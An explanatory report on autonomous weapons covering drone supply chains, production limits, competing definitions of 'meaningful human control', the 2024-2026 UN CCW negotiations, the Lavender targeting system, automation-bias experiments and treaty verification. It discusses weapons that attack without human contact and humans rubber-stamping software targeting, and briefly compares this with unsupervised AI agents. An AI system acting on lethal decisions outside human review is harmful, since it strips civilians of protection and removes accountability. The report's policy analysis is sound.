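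The invoice is strong evidence that this company was willing to supply a Russian drone plant. It does not prove that the company sold the modem in the wreckage, which could have come from a reseller. But a government needs much less proof to sanction a company than a court needs to convict someone, so even an incomplete trace can be useful.

Parts are much worse evidence of who carried out an attack, because different attackers buy the same ones. Tollast describes Chinese motors and control stations that both armies in Ukraine use. In 2022 the Russian arms maker Almaz-Antey presented an FPV drone that many experts believed was a renamed Chinese racing drone, and the company had left the Chinese brand on the control station. The brand showed where the equipment came from, but a Ukrainian unit could have owned the same model.

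At Zaporizhzhia, investigators learned more from the terrain images and computer code than from the brand of the chip. They also had an obvious suspect because of the war. After an anonymous attack in a country at peace, police might have only common parts, the remains of the explosive and whatever purchase records survived. They would probably have the most success tracing the explosive, since so few people can legally buy it.

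Onboard targeting makes a drone's parts more important as evidence, because a drone that flies without a radio link has no pilot sending signals that can be traced. With radio-controlled drones, the Chinese manufacturer DJI built a system that let authorities locate the pilots, and Russia could use it to find Ukrainian pilots until Ukraine found a way around it.

### States, armed groups and individuals

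Production is now a weak limit for states at war. Ukraine has made millions of drones a year despite air raids on its industry and restrictions on its suppliers. But it had foreign money, a large electronics workforce, and access to Chinese parts. A country without these would take longer or have to buy from an ally. The United States has the money, but in mid-2025 its factories were far behind, and it could not expect to buy from China during a war with China. Production can still constrain a state that needs drones soon.

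An armed group faces a much tighter limit, mainly because mass production takes skills that people in a small workshop lack. Allan Evans, who runs the American drone company Unusual Machines, told Tollast that anybody may be able to build a motor, but making 10,000 identical ones that meet a standard is a different problem. A group can buy parts instead, but a large order is harder to hide, as are the buildings and people needed to assemble the drones. The attacks by Islamic State and the Syrian rebels were on the scale of dozens of drones rather than thousands, which is consistent with this limit. A state sponsor could remove most of the limit by delivering finished weapons, as Iran has done for armed groups in the Middle East.

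Production hardly limits an individual. Someone who wants one drone doesn't need a factory, and a price rise of a few hundred dollars is unlikely to matter. Explosives laws, a lack of skill and the risk of getting caught do more to hold individuals back, and most importantly, very few people want to kill. None of this would stop everyone, but one person with a few drones is about as dangerous as one with existing terrorist weapons. The worry that swarms could become weapons of mass destruction applies almost entirely to states and the groups they arm.

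By contrast, only a few companies and governments can afford the chips needed to train a leading language model. Once a developer publishes the weights, however, an individual can rent a server and use the same model as a state, though the state can run many more copies.

### Whether automated factories would loosen the limit

Robots could eventually build drones without human workers, which would weaken the argument that physical production limits the danger. Automating final assembly alone would have a limited effect. Suppose labour makes up $100 of a $500 drone. A factory with no workers would make a million drones for $400 million instead of $500 million, and it would still need the same magnets, batteries and chips. Lowering the cost much further would also require automating the mines, refineries and parts factories.

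In the essay on AI risk that Asia Times republished, Noah Smith expected AI to need humans to act for it in the physical world "for years to come". AI has improved quickly since then and may speed up the design of factories and robots, but someone still has to build them. According to CSIS, the specialised plants that make infrared detectors take years to expand, and even a government at war expects to wait until 2029 for its carbon fibre.

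Partial automation could matter sooner. Evans says that what separates a factory from a hobbyist is the problem of making 10,000 identical motors, and machines are good at that. AI could also help engineers design drones that don't need whichever part is scarce. States and companies that already own factories would probably benefit first, because they have the money for the machines and a steady supply of materials. Armed groups would gain if the extra drones became cheap enough for dealers to sell them like rifles.

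## Meaningful human control

Restrictions on parts will not keep armed drones from states at war, so most proposals for limiting these weapons concern how people use them. The best known is "meaningful human control", the idea that people must understand and influence an attack enough to be accountable for it. Almost no government says it wants weapons outside human control, but governments disagree about how much control is enough and whether a commander can have it once nobody can contact the drone.

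### What counts as control

Article 36, a British campaign group, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in April 2013. It argued that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to use force with no human control, and that a person who presses a button whenever a computer prompts her, without knowing what she is attacking, is not really in control. The group concluded that control requires more than pressing a button, and left states to work out how much more.

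Article 36 asked for control over "individual attacks". This may be less strict than it sounds, because in the law of armed conflict a single attack can include many strikes. If a thousand drones searching a region for a week count as one attack, a commander could claim to control it by making one decision on the first day.

In a 2015 paper for CNAS, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre set more exact conditions. Operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon. They must know enough about the target, the weapon and the surroundings to judge whether the attack is lawful. The weapon must also be designed and tested, and the operators trained, well enough for them to control it effectively. An army can meet all of these conditions before launch. In that respect an autonomous drone resembles an artillery shell, which nobody can call back either, although a gunner chooses where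 the shell will land.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more demanding account in 2018, with two conditions, tracking and tracing. A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the morally relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. If a soldier's surrender is a reason to hold fire, the weapon has to hold fire when he raises his hands. The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and knows that others may fairly hold her responsible for it.

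On this account, control does not require constant supervision. A weapon could in theory meet the tracking condition with nobody watching, while a piloted drone could fail it because its camera is too poor to show a white flag. In practice few autonomous weapons would meet the condition, since a weapon fails if its software cannot tell a wounded man from a man lying down to shoot.

### The American standard

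The United States prefers "judgment" to "control". Its standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", comes from a Pentagon directive of November 2012, which slightly predates Article 36's phrase. Horowitz had the job of updating the directive in 2022, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The updated version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), also requires realistic testing, training and established tactics. Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the update did not radically change the policy, and called it an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks.

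The word "appropriate" is deliberately vague. A 2018 US government paper, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, calls it a flexible term because no single level of judgment suits every case. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* lists what the level depends on, including the weapon's function, the time available, the surroundings and the ways the weapon might fail. An officer could use these factors to require more human judgment in a town than on the open sea. But because the standard sets no minimum, it is hard to show that anyone has broken it.

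The policies of American allies are no more precise. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, Britain's rules call for "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) also requires officials to review it every year, which CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes as the directive's first fixed revision cycle. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version since the deadline, so the 2023 text seems to be still in force.

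A careful reader could conclude that the memorandum makes the directive stricter. It calls for national security agencies to adopt AI that is "controllable", meaning that people can monitor its operation and results and correct it when necessary. Nobody can monitor or correct a drone in flight if it has no radio link, although engineers could correct its software before the next flight. But the memorandum's main purpose is to speed up the use of AI, so the Pentagon will probably not read it that way.

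Congress may turn the standard into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee put "appropriate levels of human judgment" into its draft of the 2027 defence bill. If the bill becomes law with that wording, a defence secretary could not remove the requirement by rewriting a directive. NOTUS points out that the bill does not explain what that judgment would involve. A provision requiring the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress might do more, because it would give lawmakers cases to debate.

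### How the wording changed in Geneva

Delegates at the UN talks never reached general agreement on the word "meaningful". The United States objected to it early on, and in 2019 the expert group settled on the neutral phrase "human-machine interaction" in its guiding principles. By November 2024 the Chair's draft used "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This looks like a compromise, because it combines "judgement", the American word, with "control", the campaigners' word, and lets the amount required vary with context. Delegates were still debating what the phrase meant in September 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025).

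| Draft | Human role | What the change gave up |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | The minimum that "meaningful" implied |
| December 2025 | The same phrase, as something "needed" for lawful use | Earlier language on predictability, traceability and reliability, restored by July |
| July 2026 | Human judgement and control, with a list of measures | The restriction to military objects |
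| September 2026 | "Control and human judgment" | "Human" directly before "control", and several supporting requirements |

*GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that some participants at a January 2026 consultation noted that the December draft had lost earlier language on predictability, traceability and reliability. Others wanted the text to require humans to always keep control of a weapon's critical functions. One delegation asked for a ban on systems that do not allow meaningful human control. The draft prohibited the use of weapons whose effects nobody could anticipate and limit, but it did not ban weapons just for lacking human control.

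The restriction to military objects would have ruled out using these weapons against people and guarded against outdated information. The ICRC wanted it to cover only things that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, because they do not switch between civilian and military use. By contrast, it gave the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and then goes back to ordinary passengers before the strike.

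The dispute over word order in September had some substance, because "control" without "human" could include control by software. On 1 September, Bonnie Docherty asked delegates to link "human" to both nouns (Human Rights Watch, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts*, 2026). Greece also preferred the earlier order but, according to a United Nations transcript, accepted the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. The practical loss is therefore probably small.

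Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists other, more important deletions: references to ethical considerations, design and development, and predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The ICRC had called the requirements for testing and predictability essential to making human control meaningful. If nobody can predict what a weapon will do, limits set before launch offer little assurance of control.

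According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), on 3 September the Chair kept a paragraph containing terms that some delegations did not accept as established in the law of war, and added explanations to save it. These were apparently the terms on predictability, which were gone a day later. The final report omits the technical standards but keeps part of the idea by requiring that people be able to understand a weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances.

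Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening the text, but does not say which state wanted each deletion. The following week, Russia's delegate said that human control is important but that states should decide its "specific forms and methods", according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute.

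Turkey accepted the report only after reading its own interpretation into the record. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate said that references to control and human judgment "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL". She added that they do not require constant, direct control at every phase of a weapon's use, and that weapons may act autonomously within mission parameters that a human has authorised.

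Existing international humanitarian law (IHL) places duties on people who plan and decide on attacks, but it contains no separate rule that humans must control a weapon. On Turkey's reading, a government that already thinks its drones are lawful doesn't have to change anything. But Acheson reports that in January the Chair had moved the phrase from the part of the draft that restated existing law to the part on rules specific to these weapons, which suggests that he saw it as more than a restatement. Turkey's statement does not bind other states, but any government that wants the phrase to mean more will have to persuade the rest.

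By then the trend was plain enough that a side event at the September session had "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title, according to the programme kept by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

### A drone that nobody can contact

When a drone cannot receive orders in flight, its commander has to exercise all her control before launch. The main ways to do this, according to the December 2025 draft, are to limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. Limiting the types of target excludes objects whose use changes. A small area lets someone check who is there, and a short flight keeps that check fairly current.

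Suppose a civilian vehicle enters the search area about every two minutes, and the software wrongly matches one in 100 of them to its target profile. If the drone's search is limited to ten minutes, about five vehicles pass, and the chance of at least one false match is about 5%. If the limit is five hours, about 150 pass, and the chance is about 78%. Limiting the drone to one attack would not change either chance, but it would stop the drone from repeating the mistake.

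These limits do not help if the target type is badly chosen. The ten drones in Alexander Kokhanovskyy's reported test probably had limits on area, time and number of attacks, but by his account they would kill everything they saw. If their commander knew that only fighting soldiers were in the area, she might meet Horowitz and Scharre's conditions. The drones would still fail the tracking condition, because nothing in their software responded to a surrender.

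Even a well-drawn limit can stop making sense while the drones are in flight. An example in Just Security describes a brigade that sends a swarm to attack a particular formation of tanks that its scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. When the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The commander approved an attack on a formation, so the swarm has to identify which tanks in the area were part of it. If it attacks the wrong vehicles, it is unclear how responsible she is. She could reduce this doubt by specifying beforehand that the drones must abandon the attack if the formation has broken up.

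### One operator and a large swarm

A radio link allows supervision, but an operator's attention is limited. Robotics researchers estimate how many robots one operator can handle with the fan-out formula, N/I + 1, where N is how long a robot can work safely without attention and I is how long the operator needs to deal with it. If each drone can fly alone for five minutes and then needs 30 seconds of attention, one person can manage 300/30 + 1 = 11 drones. This is within the range of five to 18 in recent trials, but the formula assumes that drones need attention one at a time, and if several need it at once, some have to wait.

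If 1,000 drones each find one possible target within ten minutes, an operator who looks at every target has 0.6 seconds for each. She must either approve targets in batches or use software to select which ones she reviews. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a study of people who supervise swarms mainly in disaster response, describes what the operator sees as "already filtered, fused, scored and prioritised". She can then correct only the mistakes that the software shows her.

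When an operator has more targets than she can review, the outcome depends on the drones' default. If they hold fire until she approves, she misses some enemy vehicles. If they attack unless she objects, some attacks go unchecked by any human, even though a person is watching the screen. Armies facing a fast attack will prefer the second arrangement, although some makers have reportedly been cautious. Just Security describes an Anduril drone that can carry out a whole mission with an operator only watching, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still has to approve each attack.

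Longo also warns that blame tends to fall on the operator nearest the system. This operator becomes a "moral crumple zone", named after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. An army can say that a human was in control and then punish that person for failing at an impossible task.

### Lavender and the 20-second check

The best-known account of hurried human approval concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that is not an autonomous weapon. It used data about people in Gaza to mark suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The journalist Yuval Abraham reported on it in +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024. His sources, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, told him that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war, and that a check of several hundred had found it right about 90% of the time.

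According to these officers, the army then let staff treat Lavender's output almost as an order. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, and reviewed dozens a day. He felt he added nothing except a stamp of approval. The officers also said the army had allowed strikes on junior militants that were expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians.

If the 10% error rate held for the whole list of 37,000 people, about 3,700 were on it wrongly. This is not an estimate of wrongful deaths, because the army did not attack everyone Lavender marked. At 20 seconds per person, one officer could review everyone on the list in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. Checking that the target is male can catch only cases where the software marked a woman, so it would miss a male civil servant whose pattern of phone calls resembles a militant's.

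Israel's army denied that it uses an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. It said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and confirm that an attack is lawful.

Some of this conflict may be about how the army's rules worked in practice, since an army can require an independent examination while busy officers spend 20 seconds on it. But the two sides also disagree about what Lavender is, and outsiders cannot settle that without the army's records. If the officers are right, Lavender is close to Article 36's case of the person who presses a button when the computer prompts her. It still would not be an autonomous weapon under the September characterisation, because a human chose each target, so a treaty that covered only autonomous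 weapons would not apply to it.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is undue trust in a machine's advice. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students fly a simulated aircraft while watching its gauges. Half had a computer that warned them of problems and was usually right. Those students noticed 59% of the problems it failed to warn them about, compared with 97% for students who had no computer. When the computer's advice plainly contradicted the gauges, they followed it about two thirds of the time.

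A 2024 study by Colin Holbrook and colleagues comes closer to a decision to kill. In two experiments, more than 500 people saw a quick series of aerial pictures, each marked as enemy or civilian. They then saw one of the pictures again without its mark, and had to say which it was and whether to fire a missile at it. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, people reversed their decision in most cases, which made them considerably less accurate.

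Experience with AI seems to help, though not steadily. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft identification task, with advice from either a human analyst or an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little trusted it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew more. A one-day introduction to AI could therefore lead military officers to trust it too much.

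Most of these participants were not soldiers, and nobody died if they were wrong. Officers have better training, but they are also tired, hurried and under orders. The effects would probably run in the same direction among officers, but their size could differ.

Trusting the software is sometimes reasonable. If it is right 90% of the time and a person alone is right 75% of the time, the person will do better by always accepting its advice than by ignoring it. Human review improves on the software's decisions only if the reviewer can tell which ones are wrong. Suppose the software proposes 100 targets, 10 of them mistaken, and an officer rejects 10 at random. On average she removes one mistaken target and nine correct ones, which leaves nine mistakes among 90 proposals. The error rate is still 10%, even though a human has examined every case and rejected some. To be useful, a reviewer needs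 information that the software did not have and enough time to examine it.

### Who answers for a wrongful death

Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that nobody could fairly be held responsible for what a truly autonomous weapon does, so using one is wrong. His premise is that fighting a war justly requires someone to be responsible for each death. He then considers who could be responsible when a machine commits a war crime. Its programmers may have warned of its limits, and they could not predict every choice of a system made to choose for itself. The commander sent it out but did not select the victim, and the machine itself cannot be punished because it cannot suffer.

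The usual reply to Sparrow is that commanders remain responsible because they decide to launch. A commander who releases an unreliable weapon near a village makes a reckless choice, even if she could not foresee which villager it would kill. The December 2025 draft likewise states that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". The reply works well for present weapons, which match objects to a profile that people chose. Sparrow's argument concerned machines with much more freedom, so it may become stronger as the software improves.

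Even when everyone has been careful, there may be nobody to hold responsible for a death. Suppose that the army tested the drone properly, the commander set tight limits, and the drone still killed a farmer. A court would probably convict no one, because war crimes generally require intent or knowledge, or in some courts recklessness. The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller answer that societies accept deaths without blame elsewhere. Engineers build bridges to an agreed level of safety, and if a bridge meets it but still falls, perhaps nobody deserves blame. Their comparison depends on an agreed level of safety, which autonomous weapons lack, and farmers in a war zone never agreed to the risk.

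Human decisions lead to similar accidents. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls a firefight in Afghanistan in August 2009, when he led a platoon of US Army Rangers. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was approaching, and he authorised his troops to fire. They fired at the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

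Ramos uses this case to argue for keeping humans in charge of killing in ground combat, although he accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. The example is awkward for his argument because human judgment failed, and he says that software able to spot contradictions might have helped. The case is better evidence about responsibility, because Ramos could explain what he had heard and why he believed it, and others could learn from that. If a drone keeps no record and has no communications link, its commander can explain why she launched it but not why it attacked a particular person.

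Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that real accountability requires meaningful human control. This claim is too strong for states, which are responsible for what their armed forces do whether or not an officer was in control. It is more convincing for individuals. It is fairest to hold responsible the people who had the knowledge and power to prevent the harm, and they may be the officials who approved the weapon after poor tests.

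### Reading an answer and supervising a weapon

A person who reads a language model's answer before acting on it usually has more time and more ways to check it than someone supervising a weapon in flight. Nothing happens until the reader acts, so she can wait a day, ask a colleague or consult a source the model did not write. The supervisor may have only seconds, and unless the drone needs her approval, the attack goes ahead while she thinks. She also sees the target through the weapon's own camera, so a blurred picture that misleads the software can mislead her too.

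That advantage depends on how an organisation uses the model. The officers using Lavender also reviewed a computer's output before anyone acted on it, with no drone already diving at a target, and they reportedly took 20 seconds. A bank or hospital that expects its staff to approve hundreds of a model's answers a day may get similarly hurried reviews. Agents can act without anyone reading their output. Their developers can make them wait for approval before running a dangerous command, which adds some delay, but a drone without a radio link has no way to request approval.

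## The negotiations over a treaty

Governments decide whether armies must keep any such control over their weapons, and they have discussed the question under the CCW since 2014. By the end of 2026 they had agreed on a working description of autonomous weapons and a list of principles, but not on any new law.

### From expert meetings to a report

The CCW's parties hold a review conference about every five years, at which they can add a protocol to the treaty. Informal meetings of experts from 2014 to 2016 led to the creation of the GGE at the fifth conference, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. At the sixth, in 2021, the parties could not agree to start negotiating a treaty. In 2023 they gave the group the smaller task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). Delegates were to draft the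 contents of an agreement without deciding whether it would be a treaty, a declaration or something else.

The negotiators had 30 days of formal meetings over three years, according to a United Nations transcript. On the last evening the Chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic fiction that keeps the official date from changing. The session's report is therefore dated 4 September 2026, although the session ended in the early hours of the 5th.

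The Dutch foreign minister announced that 128 states had reached consensus, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Consensus in the CCW means that no party objected, so it does not show that all 128 governments support the text. Austria said the result fell well below its expectations, and Turkey joined only on the conditions it had read into the record.

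### What the report prohibits and requires

The drafts all contained three prohibitions, which appear to have survived the final week. The December 2025 wording from the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) prohibits using an autonomous weapon that is inherently indiscriminate, causes unnecessary suffering, or otherwise cannot comply with international humanitarian law (IHL). It also prohibits using one whose effects cannot be anticipated and limited as IHL requires, and directing one at civilians.

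All of this was already unlawful with any weapon. The second prohibition is still useful because it applies before launch. It forbids a commander to send drones if she cannot say what they will do, even if they would hit only soldiers.

The report also requires legal reviews of new weapons. It requires control and human judgment as well, and delegates argued over the wording of that requirement. The report sets out measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life and measures to keep people responsible for its use.

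Much of the text removed at the end concerned predictability, reliability and ethics. Two other removals affect what a later treaty could cover. Under the December draft, states were to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. The Chair removed that paragraph on 3 September. According to the United Nations transcript, he explained that some delegations would not accept "shall", because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties that states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, and Armenia regretted the lack of any mention of transfers.

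Without that paragraph, the prohibitions mainly govern how a commander uses a weapon. Such rules are poorly suited to addressing fears of mass production, because a factory is much easier to see than a setting in a drone's software.

The final report is also narrower in scope. Human Rights Watch says it covers only international humanitarian law, whereas earlier drafts covered all international law. The Chair's summary referred to law applicable in armed conflict, which is slightly wider. Under either description, the report barely covers police use of autonomous weapons.

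Nothing in the group's report is binding. France reminded delegates that they were not writing a treaty, and Turkey said for the record that the group's work should not become the basis for one, according to the United Nations transcript. Turkey also said that "must" in the report only restates duties a state already has. This reading matters in practice because Turkey has not joined the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that requires legal reviews of new weapons.

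### The November conference

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. The ICRC, backed by the UN Secretary-General and Pope Leo, had called for binding rules within a year. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a treaty on that timetable. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's reporting, says that an overwhelming majority of the states present wanted a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

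Several counts of support were in circulation, and they measure different things.

| Number | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 2026 | Parties to the CCW, any of which can block a decision |
| 76 | September | States in favour of moving to negotiations, 70 of them CCW parties |
| 98 | Mid-November | States that support a binding protocol or are open to one |
| 163 | October | States behind a resolution in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament |

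The figure of 76 comes from Human Rights Watch, and the 98 comes from Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Support may well have grown over those ten weeks, but the difference between the counts doesn't show by how much, because the second includes states that were only open to a protocol. The largest number, the vote for a committee resolution, is the weakest evidence of support for a treaty, because the resolution is not binding and a government can vote for it without intending to sign a treaty.

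Russia objected to the agenda on the first day. Citing Politico, Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) reports that Russia also kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegates continued informally to get around its veto. The United States then proposed five years of talks on non-binding guidelines. On Friday evening the conference was running over time and negotiators were considering a non-binding deal, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026). The negotiators announced a compromise at 4:30 on Saturday morning.

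States will now "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and the expert group will report back in 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia would not accept the word "negotiate". The mandate does not specify whether the instrument will be legally binding. Løvold notes that turning it into a protocol would require another decision at a later CCW meeting, where the same states could delay again.

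ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that the effort to write rules has "run aground". The deal is a little better than the "nothing burger" that campaigners described to NPR. The new mandate is for an instrument, rather than just elements of one as before, and its two years are much closer to the one year that the ICRC wanted than to the five that Washington proposed. But the majority gave up the commitment to write law that it had come for. According to Politico, a Brazilian diplomat said that the countries pressing for rules had softened their positions in the last hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

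International humanitarian law applies to every weapon an army uses, so NPR's claim that these weapons will remain "unregulated" for at least two years is too strong. Governments disagree mainly about whether that law is enough.

### Is existing law enough?

Russia thinks existing law is enough. In September its delegate said that humanitarian law fully applies to weapons that use AI, and that he saw no convincing case for preventive restrictions. He also claimed that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. This position has some merit. The law already forbids any weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians, so a new treaty would only matter for weapons that can be used lawfully. If software became better than a frightened soldier at distinguishing a tank from a tractor, a ban could lead to more civilian deaths.

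Existing law doesn't clearly answer the questions these weapons raise, such as how large an area a drone may search or how long a commander may rely on what her scouts saw. Russia would let each state choose its own methods of human control, which would make it nearly impossible to show that any state has got them wrong. Austria's delegate wanted common rules for this reason, warning of a multitude of national interpretations. Russia also has a stake in the outcome, given what Ukrainian investigators say about the drone at Zaporizhzhia. Its claim about reducing harm is a prediction, and nobody has published evidence that an autonomous weapon has spared civilians whom a human-controlled one would have killed.

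The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people or have unpredictable effects. It would restrict the rest by type of target, area, duration, situation and scale. An anti-radar weapon like Harpy could remain legal under tight limits.

The ICRC has two separate arguments against autonomous weapons that target people, one practical and one moral. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not pose a significant risk to civilians or to soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Its legal adviser Georgia Hinds made the moral argument to NPR, saying that leaving a decision over life and death to an algorithm is not something "you can fix with better technology".

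The practical argument is stronger today because no known system can reliably recognise a surrender, but it would weaken if the software improved. The moral argument would apply however good the software became. However, artillery has killed a great many people whom no gunner chose individually, and the moral argument persuades only people who already think it is worse to be killed because a program selected them than by a stray shell.

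Some governments take a position between these two, accepting some new rules but wanting them to be flexible. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel resisted binding rules, as the United States did. The best argument for guidelines is that governments can revise them as the technology changes, and that the countries that build the weapons might accept them, whereas a treaty joined only by countries without them wouldn't restrain anyone. Britain said in September that any new process should have broad support and draw on legal, military and technical expertise.

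The objection to five more years of talks is that governments have already been talking for twelve years, while Ukraine's output of small attack drones rose about fourteenfold in three years. Austria argued in September that another mandate for discussion would settle none of the open points, because delegates who are not working towards a result have little reason to compromise.

France proposed a hybrid document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany proposed an "international instrument" that need not be a protocol. France's idea suits the two tiers fairly well, since states could make the bans binding and keep the detailed limits as guidance. But governments would try to move every disputed rule into the non-binding part.

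### The Red Cross proposal and a drone that recognises faces

The ICRC's draft ban may not cover every weapon that selects its victims by facial recognition. It covers any LAWS whose target profile "represents one or more persons", which a stored face plainly does. But the September characterisation of LAWS excludes weapons whose specific target, or specific group of targets, the attackers have already chosen.

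| Drone | Is it a LAWS? | Does the proposed ban apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Follows a man whom the pilot marked on a screen | No | No |
| Searches a town for one named man by his face | Disputed | Only if it is a LAWS |
| Searches for anyone on a list of 10,000 faces | Disputed | Only if it is a LAWS |
| Attacks any person in an area | Yes | Yes |
| Attacks any military truck in an area, killing the driver | Yes | No, because the profile describes a truck |

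The most troubling case is a ministry that loads photographs of 10,000 dissidents. It has selected each of them individually, so they fit the Chair's account of a specific group. On that reading, the ban would stop a drone sent to kill any adult man but might not stop one sent to kill everyone on a list, which is the weapon a persecuting government would want most.

A treaty could close this gap with one sentence stating that matching a person to a stored image counts as selecting a target. That sentence would be more useful than many of the phrases delegates argued over in September.

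The ban on unpredictable weapons may be of limited help because its effect depends on what governments count as predictable. Suppose a drone scans 10,000 passers-by with a false match rate of one in 100,000. Its users can predict about a 10% chance of at least one false match, but not who would be killed. If governments accept this kind of statistical estimate, a well-tested drone could comply when its images are good. If they require a commander to know who will be struck, hardly any weapon that searches for people would comply, and a separate ban on targeting people would add little.

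Either ban would also be part of the CCW, which covers wars between states and civil wars but not riots or isolated violence. Facial recognition is most useful for assassination and persecution, and much of that happens in peacetime. The ICRC warns that police could end up using weapons built to kill people in war. Its proposal would forbid states to develop these weapons as well as use them, which would help because a government that never built them could not use them against its own citizens.

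### Checking a weapon that an update can change

Inspectors can count missiles and weigh uranium, but they may not be able to tell from a drone's hardware whether it picks its own targets. After they approve a drone, they might have no way of knowing if a technician loads new software.

Inspectors could ask for a digital fingerprint of the software, a short number computed from the program that changes if anyone alters it. This would prove which version was on a drone on the day of the inspection, but it would not stop anyone from replacing the software afterwards. Inspectors would also need the source code or long tests to find out what the approved version does. In its September statement, Turkey rejected any reading of the report that would require states to share source code or training data, and other arms exporters are unlikely to be more willing to share them.

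The December draft relied on states to police themselves. Each state was to review any change to an existing weapon that significantly affected how it identifies, selects or attacks targets, which a conscientious army would do anyway.

Checking after an attack is more promising. A treaty could require each weapon to record what it detected and why it attacked, and require states to produce these records when accused of a crime. Small attack drones usually destroy themselves, so the record would have to survive the explosion or reach the army some other way, which is hard without a radio link. States would probably hide some records by claiming they were lost. Still, if a state could never produce a record, other countries would be less likely to believe its denials.

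Bans without inspections do not always fail, but in the worst failure, the Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty against biological weapons, which has no inspectors, and then ran an enormous secret programme. A ban on autonomous weapons probably would not stop a state determined to cheat either, but it could do more to disrupt the open market. STM advertised the Kargu-2's autonomy to customers, and a company cannot easily advertise a feature that its own government has outlawed. The training and orders needed for a million autonomous drones are also much harder to hide than those needed for a hundred.

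### Blinding lasers and landmines

Supporters of a treaty cite the 1995 protocol in which the CCW's parties banned laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. The ICRC credits the protocol with stopping these weapons before their use became widespread. It is the best precedent for acting early, and it came from the same forum, under the same consensus rule.

Blinding lasers were also easier to ban. Armies had other ways to disable a soldier, and the protocol let them keep lasers for measuring distance and guiding bombs. Autonomous weapons, by contrast, help armies in Ukraine cope with jamming, which they face every day. The ICRC's narrower proposed ban on targeting people would still allow weapons that attack tanks and radars, which account for much of the military value. But both armies in Ukraine also use small drones to hunt individual soldiers, so even the narrower ban would require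 them to give up something they want.

The two texts also define their weapons differently. The laser protocol depends on what a weapon was "specifically designed" to do, so a rangefinder that accidentally blinds someone is not banned. The September characterisation depends on what a system can do, so a manufacturer could not avoid the definition by saying that its drone was designed for terminal guidance and merely happened to have another mode. But far more existing weapons would also fall under the rules, which gives more armies a reason to object.

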